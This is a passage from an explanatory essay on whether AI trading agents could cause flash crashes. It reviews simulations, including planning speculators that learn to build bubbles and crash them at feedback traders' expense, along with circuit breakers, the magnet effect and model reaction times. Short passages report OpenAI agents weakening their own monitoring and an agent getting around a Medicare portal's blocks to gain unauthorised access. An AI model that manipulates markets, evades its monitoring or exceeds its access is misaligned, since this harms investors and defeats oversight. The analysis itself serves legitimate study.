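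In one version, the investment either pays in full or fails completely. At a strength of 0.8, an investor who stays while everyone else does receives 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. Q-learners left far too often in this version, although the average return from staying is still 1.6 and the risk should not matter to an investor who cares only about average returns. With the study's learning rate (α = 0.1), five failures in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, just below the payoff for leaving. A learner that then leaves every time gets no new evidence of how often staying pays. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

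Anand and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons through the problem without training in the game. The risk of failure hardly affected its choices. But when the best choice depended on what the others would do, copies of R1 with identical instructions predicted this differently, and only some left. They agreed more when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the economy.

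No investor in this game could gain from a run, because the payoff for leaving is the same however many others leave. The Q-learners made the fund more fragile by mistake and at their own expense. This fits the view that interaction between agents can do harm even when none of them has a harmful goal.

### Building a bubble in order to sell

Dou's 2026 paper on AI planning provides the clearest evidence of traders causing instability for profit, in a case of learned market manipulation. The simulated market contains a few large, well-informed speculators; positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen; and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price but face limits on what they can do.

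The speculators learn by trial and error, as in the 2025 work, but also have a planning module that predicts how an action now will change the market later. Nobody tells them to manipulate anything, and they do not communicate. When feedback trading is strong, they learn to trade aggressively in the same direction until a bubble forms, then unwind their positions together at the feedback investors' expense. According to Goldstein's summary of this research, the unwinding produces a crash-like reversal. The speculators can also drive the price below its value, creating a "negative bubble" that is closer to a flash crash.

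Dou identifies two reasons why this kind of coordination is harder than holding back together. Once the price is high, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, for instance by selling before the others do. And if one of them fails to take part at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. The learners overcame both problems with a more elaborate price trigger.

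Dou's result directly supports the critics' claim that an ordinary profit motive can lead an agent to enlarge a disturbance. It does not show how often this would happen in real markets. The agent had the opportunity because Dou built strong feedback trading into the simulation, along with a small group of traders large enough to move the price. Comparing the result with the 2025 experiments also does not prove that planning was necessary, because those experiments used a different market, in which assets lasted only one period.

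Real markets do contain some feedback trading, such as stop-loss orders, and many of the DeepSeek agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation also sold as the price fell. If many ordinary AI agents react the same way, a planning agent could profit by triggering that reaction. Defenders of the flash crash comparison worry about this herding, and it may be what makes the planning agents that critics describe profitable.

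### What each market rewarded

These studies reach different results partly because their agents earned rewards for different things. An agent cannot learn to exploit instability in a market where doing so never increases its reward.

| Study | Could instability pay? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | No, only accurate forecasts paid | Adapted to others |
| Anand and colleagues | No, leaving always paid the same | Q-learners adapted, to their own cost |
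| Dou and colleagues, 2025 | Not by building a bubble, as each asset lasted one period | Adapted to one another and profited from mispricing |
| Ouyang and Sui | Yes, by selling to a later buyer | Stated that they were trying to profit from a bubble |
| Dou, 2026 | Yes, by creating a bubble and selling | Caused instability and profited from it |

The first three studies are therefore weak evidence that learning agents are harmless, because they gave the agents little or no opportunity to make Flo's kind of trade. Dou's study is good evidence that learners can find such a trade when one exists, but it provides little evidence of how often such trades exist. None of these experiments used a language-model agent that could have planned a crash and profited from it.

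A trader can profit while prices become more volatile without exploiting anyone. In a theoretical model by Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), a Q-learner adjusts how much it buys based on recent returns, which its own trading has affected, and this loop makes prices more volatile. Yet if the other investors have strong reasons to share risk, the Q-learner can earn a profit and leave investors better off on average. One has to know where a learner's profit comes from before calling its behaviour exploitation.

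### None of this required speed

None of the agents gained by reacting faster than the others. Saxena et al. and Anand et al. calculated results only after every agent had chosen, and Ouyang and Sui matched all the orders in a round together. The speculators in the 2025 experiments by Dou et al. also traded simultaneously. Dou attributes the planners' bubbles to planning and strong feedback trading, without appealing to faster reactions. Human participants had already produced bubbles at human speed in the game that Saxena et al. used.

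This limits what frequent batch auctions, the proposed remedy for sniping, could achieve. Ouyang and Sui's market already ran as a series of batch auctions and still produced bubbles. Slowing all traders to the same pace would not remove the profit from creating or riding a bubble.

Speed helps with learning. Each Q-learner in the European Central Bank study trained for 500,000 rounds, which would take nearly 1,400 years at one round a day. A firm would have to simulate most of those rounds, and the training would be only as good as the simulated market. Language models may not need this training, since Gemini-3-Flash changed its strategy within a single game of 50 periods.

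## Do automatic pauses work on participants who expect them?

The five-second pause of 2010 interrupted programs whose rules, as far as anyone knows, didn't account for it. Prices then recovered, but critics of the flash crash comparison doubt the pause would have helped against traders who expected it. Stock markets provide evidence on this, because exchanges publish their halt rules and traders have time to plan around them.

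### Why a pause can help

A falling market can behave like a bank run, with people selling mainly because they expect others to sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes the circuit breaker as the standard regulatory tool against such runs. A pause breaks the feedback between falling prices and selling, because a rule that sells when the price drops has no new price to react to. It also gives potential buyers time to check for news. The exchange can then match the waiting orders in a single auction, so sellers don't have to take whatever bids are left.

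The US adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The official inquiry into that crash argued that disorder had already stopped trading in places, and that planned halts would be better than chaotic ones. This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

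Pauses work on simulated traders that cannot anticipate them. In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), mistaken orders pushed down the price in a market of agents that follow rules, including stop-losses. A circuit breaker curbed the fall about as well as a price limit, which bans trades beyond a set price, when both used the same price range and time span. But the study cites earlier work on real markets, where some traders rush to sell as an index nears its halt level.

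### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is a rush to trade as the price nears a halt level, which makes the halt more likely. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how it could arise among sensible traders. As Jian, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, his model has two periods and includes traders who must trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Without a breaker, these traders spread their orders over both periods. If a halt might shut them out of the second period, they trade everything in the first.

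Suppose a fund has to sell 2,000 shares today, and every 1,000 it sells lowers the price by $1 until new buyers arrive a few hours later. The price is $96, and the exchange will halt trading for the day if it falls to $94. The fund would normally sell 1,000 shares in the morning and 1,000 in the afternoon, after the price had recovered from $95 to $96, for an average of $95.50 a share. But if bad news triggered the halt at noon, the fund would be left with 1,000 unsold shares. So it sells all 2,000 in the morning for an average of $95, which lowers the price to $94 and triggers the halt it feared.

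Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller "satellite" market. In this case, traders move to the satellite, so prices swing less on the main market and more on the satellite.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect even in a model where nobody is forced to sell and the market otherwise works perfectly. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. This is safe enough while the optimists can sell some shares after bad news. If the market closes, they can't sell, and a large loss could leave them unable to repay, so they pay off their loans before the closure. The pessimists then have nobody to lend to and must put all their money into shares, which they will do only at a price they consider fair. The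 price at closure therefore depends on the pessimists alone, however little of the wealth they own.

Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and optimists own 80% of the wealth. In an open market the price is roughly the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, or $98. Now suppose the exchange announces that it will close for the day if the price falls to $88.

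| Bad news lowers both valuations by | Optimists' valuation | Pessimists' valuation | Price with no halt rule | Price with the halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $90 | $98 | Below $98 |
| $2 | $98 | $88 | $96 | $88, and the market closes |
| $10 | $90 | $80 | $88 | Already closed |

News worth $2 a share is enough to close the market, although without the rule only news worth $10 would have brought the price that low. Even before any news, the price is below $98, because optimists borrow less when a halt is possible. The rule distorts the price most when pessimists own little of the wealth. If they owned 60% of it, the price after the $2 of news would have been $92 without the rule, so the rule would lower it by $4 instead of $8.

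Chen and his co-authors warn that a regulator who uses price records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often the breaker will halt trading, and may set the threshold too close. Those records come from traders who had no breaker to anticipate. The paper also finds a benefit, as a breaker makes very large price ranges within a day less likely.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model in the published version of the paper. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest halt level. As the distance shrank, volume rose, prices became more volatile and downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the halt level. The model predicts this pattern, but a market gets near a halt level only on a very bad day, when prices are volatile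 for other reasons too.

### China in January 2016

China's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% in three months of 2015. The country's securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the index from the previous day's close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. and trading paused for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7%. The regulator defended the rule the next morning in a statement printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), saying that the breaker had provided some of the intended cooling-off and that the market would need time to adapt.

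Tang (2016) reported in a Shanghai newspaper that on Thursday 7 January the index had fallen 5% by about 9:42 a.m., and that its loss reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended. Trading had lasted 14 minutes in total. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) calls it the shortest trading day ever recorded in China. That evening the exchanges suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Kankanews (2016) quotes the regulator's explanation that there was a magnet effect, in which some investors traded early as the index neared the threshold and so pushed it there faster.

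Investors had many other reasons to sell that week. Professional investors interviewed for Li's *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显* (2016), in the China Securities Journal, pointed to the falling yuan, a plunge in oil prices and losses on foreign markets, though they thought the breaker had made the herding worse. Xie and Yiu (2016) stressed in *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall* that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was also about to expire. Others thought the thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that the same rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

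Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a halt level, the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, and the supply of resting orders did not grow to match. In a comparison period before the rule existed, the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but approaching the would-be threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

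This is the best evidence that the breaker itself did some of the damage, but it comes from a rule that lasted four days and halted trading on two of them. Jian and colleagues also assume that no major economic shocks occurred during those days, which is hard to reconcile with the news about the yuan and oil.

### Later halts in the United States

The US had an experience much like China's in 1997, and the rules that it eventually adopted did better in 2020.

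| Date | First halt | Second threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | Down 4.5%, for 30 minutes | About 7%, which closed the market for the day | Reached it in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | Down 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, for the rest of the day | Reached it in under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | Down 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, for the rest of the day | Reached it in about 2 minutes |
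| US, 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 | Down 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | Never reached it |

According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the consensus after 1997 was that the two US circuit-breaker thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the 2010 crash the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the lowest threshold, so the exchanges cut the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% and switched to the broader S&P 500.

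Part of the contrast between China and the US comes from the spacing of their thresholds. China's second threshold was only two percentage points below the first. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell more than 9%, two points past the first US threshold, on three of the four days with halts, so a two-point gap would have closed the US market early on all three. A second halt soon after the first is therefore weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market that is still falling will reach a nearby threshold anyway.

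Experts disagree about whether the US circuit breaker had a "magnet effect" in 2020, drawing prices toward its thresholds. The Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support one at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6% on 11 March, then turned back without triggering a halt, and that on the other days it settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. Volatility also subsided soon after each reopening. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back before the halts instead of rushing to sell, and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

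Both bodies have a stake in the exchanges' rules, and where the index settled after a halt doesn't show whether people rushed to sell before it. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, so there was hardly time to rush. Any rush that day would have happened overnight in the futures, which had already hit their own limit. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports more mixed results, with falls seeming to speed up towards the threshold but the market mostly stabilising near it. Hui Chen, who led the work on the magnet effect, told Vereckey that he found no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market in March 2020 and that it would probably have been fine without the halts, though that can't be tested.

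Research on other markets is also divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwanese and Korean shares, but also one that found US Treasury bond futures prices tended to reverse as they approached the limit. Most of these studies concern price limits on single assets, because market-wide halts are rare.

### Price bands and the halts of 24 August 2015

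After 2010, US regulators also introduced a safeguard for individual shares called limit up-limit down. It bars trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. Because the band follows the recent price, a share can fall a long way over several hours without a pause, and no fixed price triggers a pause all day that traders could rush to trade ahead of.

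Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared the bands with the simpler single-share breakers they replaced. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares and more common in the rest. Prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses dealt with a brief shortage of orders, as intended. But the bands did not reduce the number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of absurd prices like those seen in 2010.

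US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, which severely tested the bands. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many assets and trade like shares. Nearly half of the shares these funds held had not started trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading just as the supply of resting orders shrank.

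The market-wide breaker did not stop trading, although a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%. SEC staff explained in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) that the official index showed a fall of only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened.

Traders didn't need to anticipate a halt for any of this to happen, which fits the view that safeguards can interact badly without anyone planning it. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the bands had worked but that the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules may have added to the volatility. The exchanges agreed to harmonise those rules the following year, as Compliance Week reported in *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). By March 2020, some exchanges extended reopening auctions that were about to produce an extreme price. Funds that traded under this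 rule were less likely to need another pause soon after reopening, according to the Working Group.

### From early sellers to planning agents

The traders who anticipated these halts were mostly people, some using programs they had set up beforehand, so foresight can weaken a pause even without AI. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a study of the Tehran stock exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the effect. AI agents that expect a halt might also sell early, and copies of one model might do so all at once.

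The 2010 pause may have been less vulnerable to this than the Chinese breaker. Traders have much less reason to leave early to avoid a five-second pause than to avoid a closure for the rest of the day. The 2010 trigger also depended on how far waiting stop orders would move the price, so traders had no fixed price at which to expect a pause. The pause might therefore have worked even on traders who knew the rule.

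Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, triggering a halt by volatility instead of price level reduces the magnet effect. But an agent that traded heavily enough might also influence the volatility measure, and evidence from ordinary investors does not test that possibility. Anyone designing the market-wide breakers or kill switches that Breeden has raised for AI trading would also have to choose what triggers them and how long they last.

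Selling before a halt also leaves the halt itself intact, so these cases provide little evidence about agents that might interfere with a safeguard. Outside finance, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. The company said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

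An agent might not need to interfere with a safeguard that left it enough time to act. In March 2020 the US stock exchanges halted share trading automatically, but staff at the futures exchange, CME, halted the matching futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts were traded in the gap, according to the Working Group. CME let those trades stand. A trader prepared for the halt could have used that minute to sell futures after share trading had stopped. An automatic signal between the exchanges would remove most of the gap.

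## Can a system deliberate and still outpace those who must stop it?

The minute between the share halts and the futures halts of March 2020 was long enough for a prewritten program to trade, but an agent that had to devise the trade in that time would have needed to be quick. Critics of the flash crash comparison fear an agent that plans during a crisis, before people or safeguards can respond. Defenders of the comparison can reply that such an agent may not exist, since planning takes time and trading programs are fast partly because they compute so little.

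### How long one step takes

A program that trades against an outdated quote compares a few numbers and sends a message. But a language model writes out its reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so longer plans delay its actions. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take 64 tokens a second as a realistic speed. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly 16 seconds. In one of their tests, a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds re-checking its first move and ran out of time.

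The table compares average times. The slowest model figure comes from a similar test in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the other model figures come from Tang and colleagues.

| Who or what responds | Time |
|---|---|
| Trading programs, in the most common kind of race | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| A person, to a sudden sound | 0.14 seconds |
| Jev 1.13, a model that only picks from listed options | 0.47 seconds |
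| A person playing a computer game, between actions | 0.87 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 4.0 seconds |
| Kimi K3, high reasoning effort | 7.2 seconds |
| GPT-6.1-sol, medium reasoning effort | 19 seconds |

Astra's four seconds are 400,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond race. A language model that thinks before each trade therefore can't compete with high-frequency programs, and is also slower than an alert person at simple reactions.

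But to stop an agent, people usually have to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do, rather than react by reflex, and here the agents look much faster. On web tasks such as bidding in a live auction or booking a seat before it sells out, Tang and colleagues found that Astra succeeded 52% of the time and human participants 7%. In games, people did better, succeeding 72% of the time compared with 32% for the best agent. The participants were recruited online and were new to the tasks, so the web result may be weak evidence about trained supervisors.

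### Language models that trade against the clock

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested how delay affects a language model's results when money is at stake. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They also varied how many bits the computer used for each number, since fewer bits make a model faster but less accurate.

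The trading test replayed Nvidia and Amazon share prices from 5 August 2024. Each agent started with $10,000. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the agents received the same information and had to decide whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranked them by response time and gave faster agents better prices, an advantage that shrank steadily as the delay grew.

| Model size | Bits per number | Response time | Gain or loss in the day |
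|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1.30 seconds | +17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 0.80 seconds | +23.1% |
| 14 billion | 8, but 4 in a fifth of the layers | 0.71 seconds | +26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8, but 4 in two-fifths of the layers | 0.62 seconds | +12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 0.62 seconds | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 0.39 seconds | −12.9% |

Compressing the large model to make it faster helped until the compression began to worsen its decisions. The 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed, and its faster versions lost more, which Kang and colleagues suggest is because answering sooner only makes a poor trader lose money faster.

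The second test was the fighting game Street Fighter. The best player was a model with 3 billion parameters that responded in 0.195 seconds. It ranked ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model that took 0.354 seconds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model responded in 0.142 seconds but did badly. It chose worse moves, and its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second. A smaller, faster model therefore wins when it is just good enough for the task, delay hurts performance, and the environment lets it act faster.

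The trading result is hard to apply to a real market. It covers two shares on one day, and no trading desk expects to gain 26% in a day. More importantly, every contestant was a language model, so one that took 0.7 seconds to answer could still make the most money. Kang and colleagues note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds. A high-frequency firm would have taken these trades before any of the models answered.

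### The same tasks with the clock paused

Newer tests separate slowness from lack of skill by running the same task twice, once live and once paused while the model thinks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) does this with 100 small visual games. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra passed 75% of the games when they paused for it, 57% at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, and 9% live. Extra reasoning raised the pass rate from 58% to 75% when the games paused, but by only one percentage point when they ran live.

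In Pan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6.1-sol beat the much faster Jev in five of six types of game when the game paused for each move. When the games ran in real time, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Both scores are low, so speed without judgment is not enough either.

A model that always finds the right decision can still act on outdated ones much of the time if it is slow. Suppose the right decision changes 20 times in two minutes and the model needs three seconds to find it. After each change, the old answer stays in force for three seconds, which adds up to 60 of the 120 seconds. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measured this effect in simulated workplaces such as a call centre and an assembly line. OpenAI's Astra was right 99.9% of the time when delay didn't count, but its correct answer was in force only about half the time, averaged over a range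 of speeds.

Training partly determines how severe the trade-off is, and developers have mostly trained agents on tasks that pause while the agent reasons. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two simple games that kept running while it reasoned, and sped the games up as training went on. When they cut its thinking time to an eighth, it lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on. The same model trained on games that paused lost at least 97%. It would be unwise to rely on today's figures as a lasting safeguard, although these results don't show a deliberating model acting anywhere near microsecond speeds.

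### An agent that writes its own fast program

An agent can also avoid the trade-off by thinking first and writing code to carry out the fast actions. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write programs during the games, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In one game, where it had to type a code on a keyboard whose keys kept moving, it wrote a script that found each key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

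A trading firm divides the work the same way, but with people instead of an agent in the slow loop. The big difference is that Astra wrote and used its scripts within a single game, whereas Navinder Sarao and his programmers took weeks or months to revise his. At four seconds a step, an agent could take about 200 steps in the thirteen and a half minutes between the start of the 2010 sale and the exchange's five-second pause, but only one during the pause.

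Between revisions, though, the script is a fixed strategy like the trading algorithms of 2010, and it can go wrong in the same ways. The flash crash is therefore a fair guide to what the script might do while its author is thinking. It is less useful for predicting what happens next, because the author might repair a faulty script much sooner than Knight Capital's staff did, or replace a blocked script with one that gets past the block.

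Even when writing code, Astra scored far below the 75% it achieved with the games paused. Aggarwal and Welleck note that such scripts are hard to write when the agent can't prepare for what it will need to react to, and a market crash may well be such a case. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had an older model, DeepSeek's R1, write its plans as code. Compared with choosing actions directly, writing code helped in a game about crossing a busy road but did worse in two more complicated games.

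A slow model can also write instructions, rather than code, for a fast one. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write rules for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help during play. The improvement was large but started from a low score, and it depended on many practice games. A trader preparing for a rare crash would have to simulate that practice.

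### Many models at once

Running more copies raises the number of actions per second without making any copy quicker. A thousand agents that each need four seconds per step together take 250 steps a second, but none can respond to a surprise in less than four seconds. Copies help most when the work divides into independent pieces, such as scanning many software projects for security flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that within about two months of introducing its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic had used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had identified 23,019 possible flaws.

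Exploiting a crash is harder to divide among copies of a system. A thousand copies could each watch a different share, but a plan in which each trade depends on the result of the last would take them as long as it would take one copy.

Two models can also share a task, with one acting while the other thinks. Wen and colleagues ran a fast model alongside a slow planner and let the fast one read the planner's unfinished reasoning. As they cut the time per move to an eighth, the planner's score when working alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while the pair's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast model alone moved in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Lin and Wang also found that a fast model corrected by a slow one could beat every model they tested on its own, though the best pair still had the right decision in force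 only about 69% of the time.

These pairs are the closest systems in the research to what critics fear, because they plan and react at the same time. So far they have done this in games and simulated offices, over seconds rather than microseconds.

### When nobody responds for months

An agent that takes several seconds per step still outpaces the people who must stop it if nobody checks on it for weeks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

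The dates below come mostly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing older tests | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox | 84 |
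| 11 September | Someone reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The health agency alerts Australia's cyber-security authority | 89 |
| 22 September | The health agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

About two months passed before anyone noticed the breach, and OpenAI then took nearly four more weeks to disclose it, which it attributed to checking the facts. The government's own systems had also missed the breach, and Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. Nobody was trying to stop the agent while it acted, and there may have been nothing left to stop by the time people responded. The 84 days are therefore a delay in discovering and disclosing the breach, not strictly a delay in responding to it.

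The agent did not need to use this delay on purpose. Albanese said that the portal had blocked it and that it had found a way around the blocks, which fits the definition of a goal-directed agent. But that does not show that it planned around the time people take to respond. An agent looking for statistics had little to gain from three months of secrecy, and neither OpenAI nor the government has suggested that it hid its actions. Press accounts do not describe its reasoning, so it is not known whether it considered detection. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is closer to deliberately lengthening the delay, but the company could not explain that behaviour.

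People set the goal of the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code tool. The AI did 80–90% of the work, against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic reported that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, and that at its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. A model usually takes seconds to complete one step, so that pace probably came from parallel work or from tools that send many requests at once.

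The human operators gained from this pace because they could cover more targets before defenders reacted. They presumably wanted to go unnoticed, as spies generally do. There is no public evidence that the model itself planned around the defenders' delay. The case therefore shows planning and speed together in one operation, but people still made some of the most important choices.

The gap between finding and fixing software flaws is a slower and much larger example. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them, of which 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn.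 Of the rest, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers, 193 were waiting to be reported, and 217 were fixed. VulnCheck, the security firm behind this analysis, adds in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that nearly 12,000 findings had arrived since September, but only 15 fixes.

These figures exaggerate the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Many findings are also minor or mistaken. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 were not security flaws.

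But checking which reports matter is slow human work. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Even a model working for the people responsible for software can outpace them by producing more reports than they can read.

The model did not exploit the delay here, since its users had asked it to find flaws so that someone would repair them. Any benefit would go to an attacker with a similar model. Developers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or until a fix is ready, as Help Net Security explains, but this protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw first. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the recorded harm has so far been much smaller than the opportunity for attackers.

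## Is speed alone new in kind, or only speed joined to goals?

An agent that deliberately exploited people's slowness sounds more dangerous than a program that was only faster than they were. But whether it would be "new in kind" depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least three ways.

### Three readings of "new in kind"

"New in kind" can mean that no person can intervene during the event, that existing safeguards fail rather than merely needing to work faster, or that the harm has a causal mechanism that slower or simpler systems lack. The evidence supports a different answer for each meaning.

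| If "new in kind" means that... | Is speed alone new in kind? | Is speed joined to goals? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody can intervene during the event | Yes, but machines crossed this line decades ago | Yes, for the same reason |
| existing safeguards fail, however fast they are | Mostly no | Yes for some safeguards, no for others |
| a new causal mechanism appears | Probably not, though an old one can run much further | Yes within a single event, though people have long done the same thing slowly |

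Speed alone is enough to keep people from intervening. Nobody had time for a considered decision in the last seconds before the 2010 pause, and Johnson and colleagues counted thousands of price moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds.

This reading is too broad. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that an airbag system has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and that electronics could manage this by the early 1970s. No driver could react that fast, but hardly anyone thinks this makes a car crash a new kind of danger. The problem also arises without machines. Sandberg notes that an empire loses a province if the rebels can build an army before troops arrive from the capital. The problem is also a matter of degree. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington,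 which leaves time for a phone call, but only about 5 between Islamabad and Delhi.

On this reading, speed alone is enough to create a difference in kind, but the trading programs of 2010 already had that speed, so there is no reason to treat an AI agent differently from them. The reading about safeguards matters more in practice because it determines whether regulators can speed up their existing safeguards or need something else.

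### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

For a process that doesn't change its behaviour, the harm is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the response delay:

harm ≈ damage per minute × minutes until someone or something stops it

Knight Capital's accident in August 2012 is a good test of whether speed alone is new in kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installed new trading code on seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused an old on-off setting, which on the eighth server still switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer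 orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

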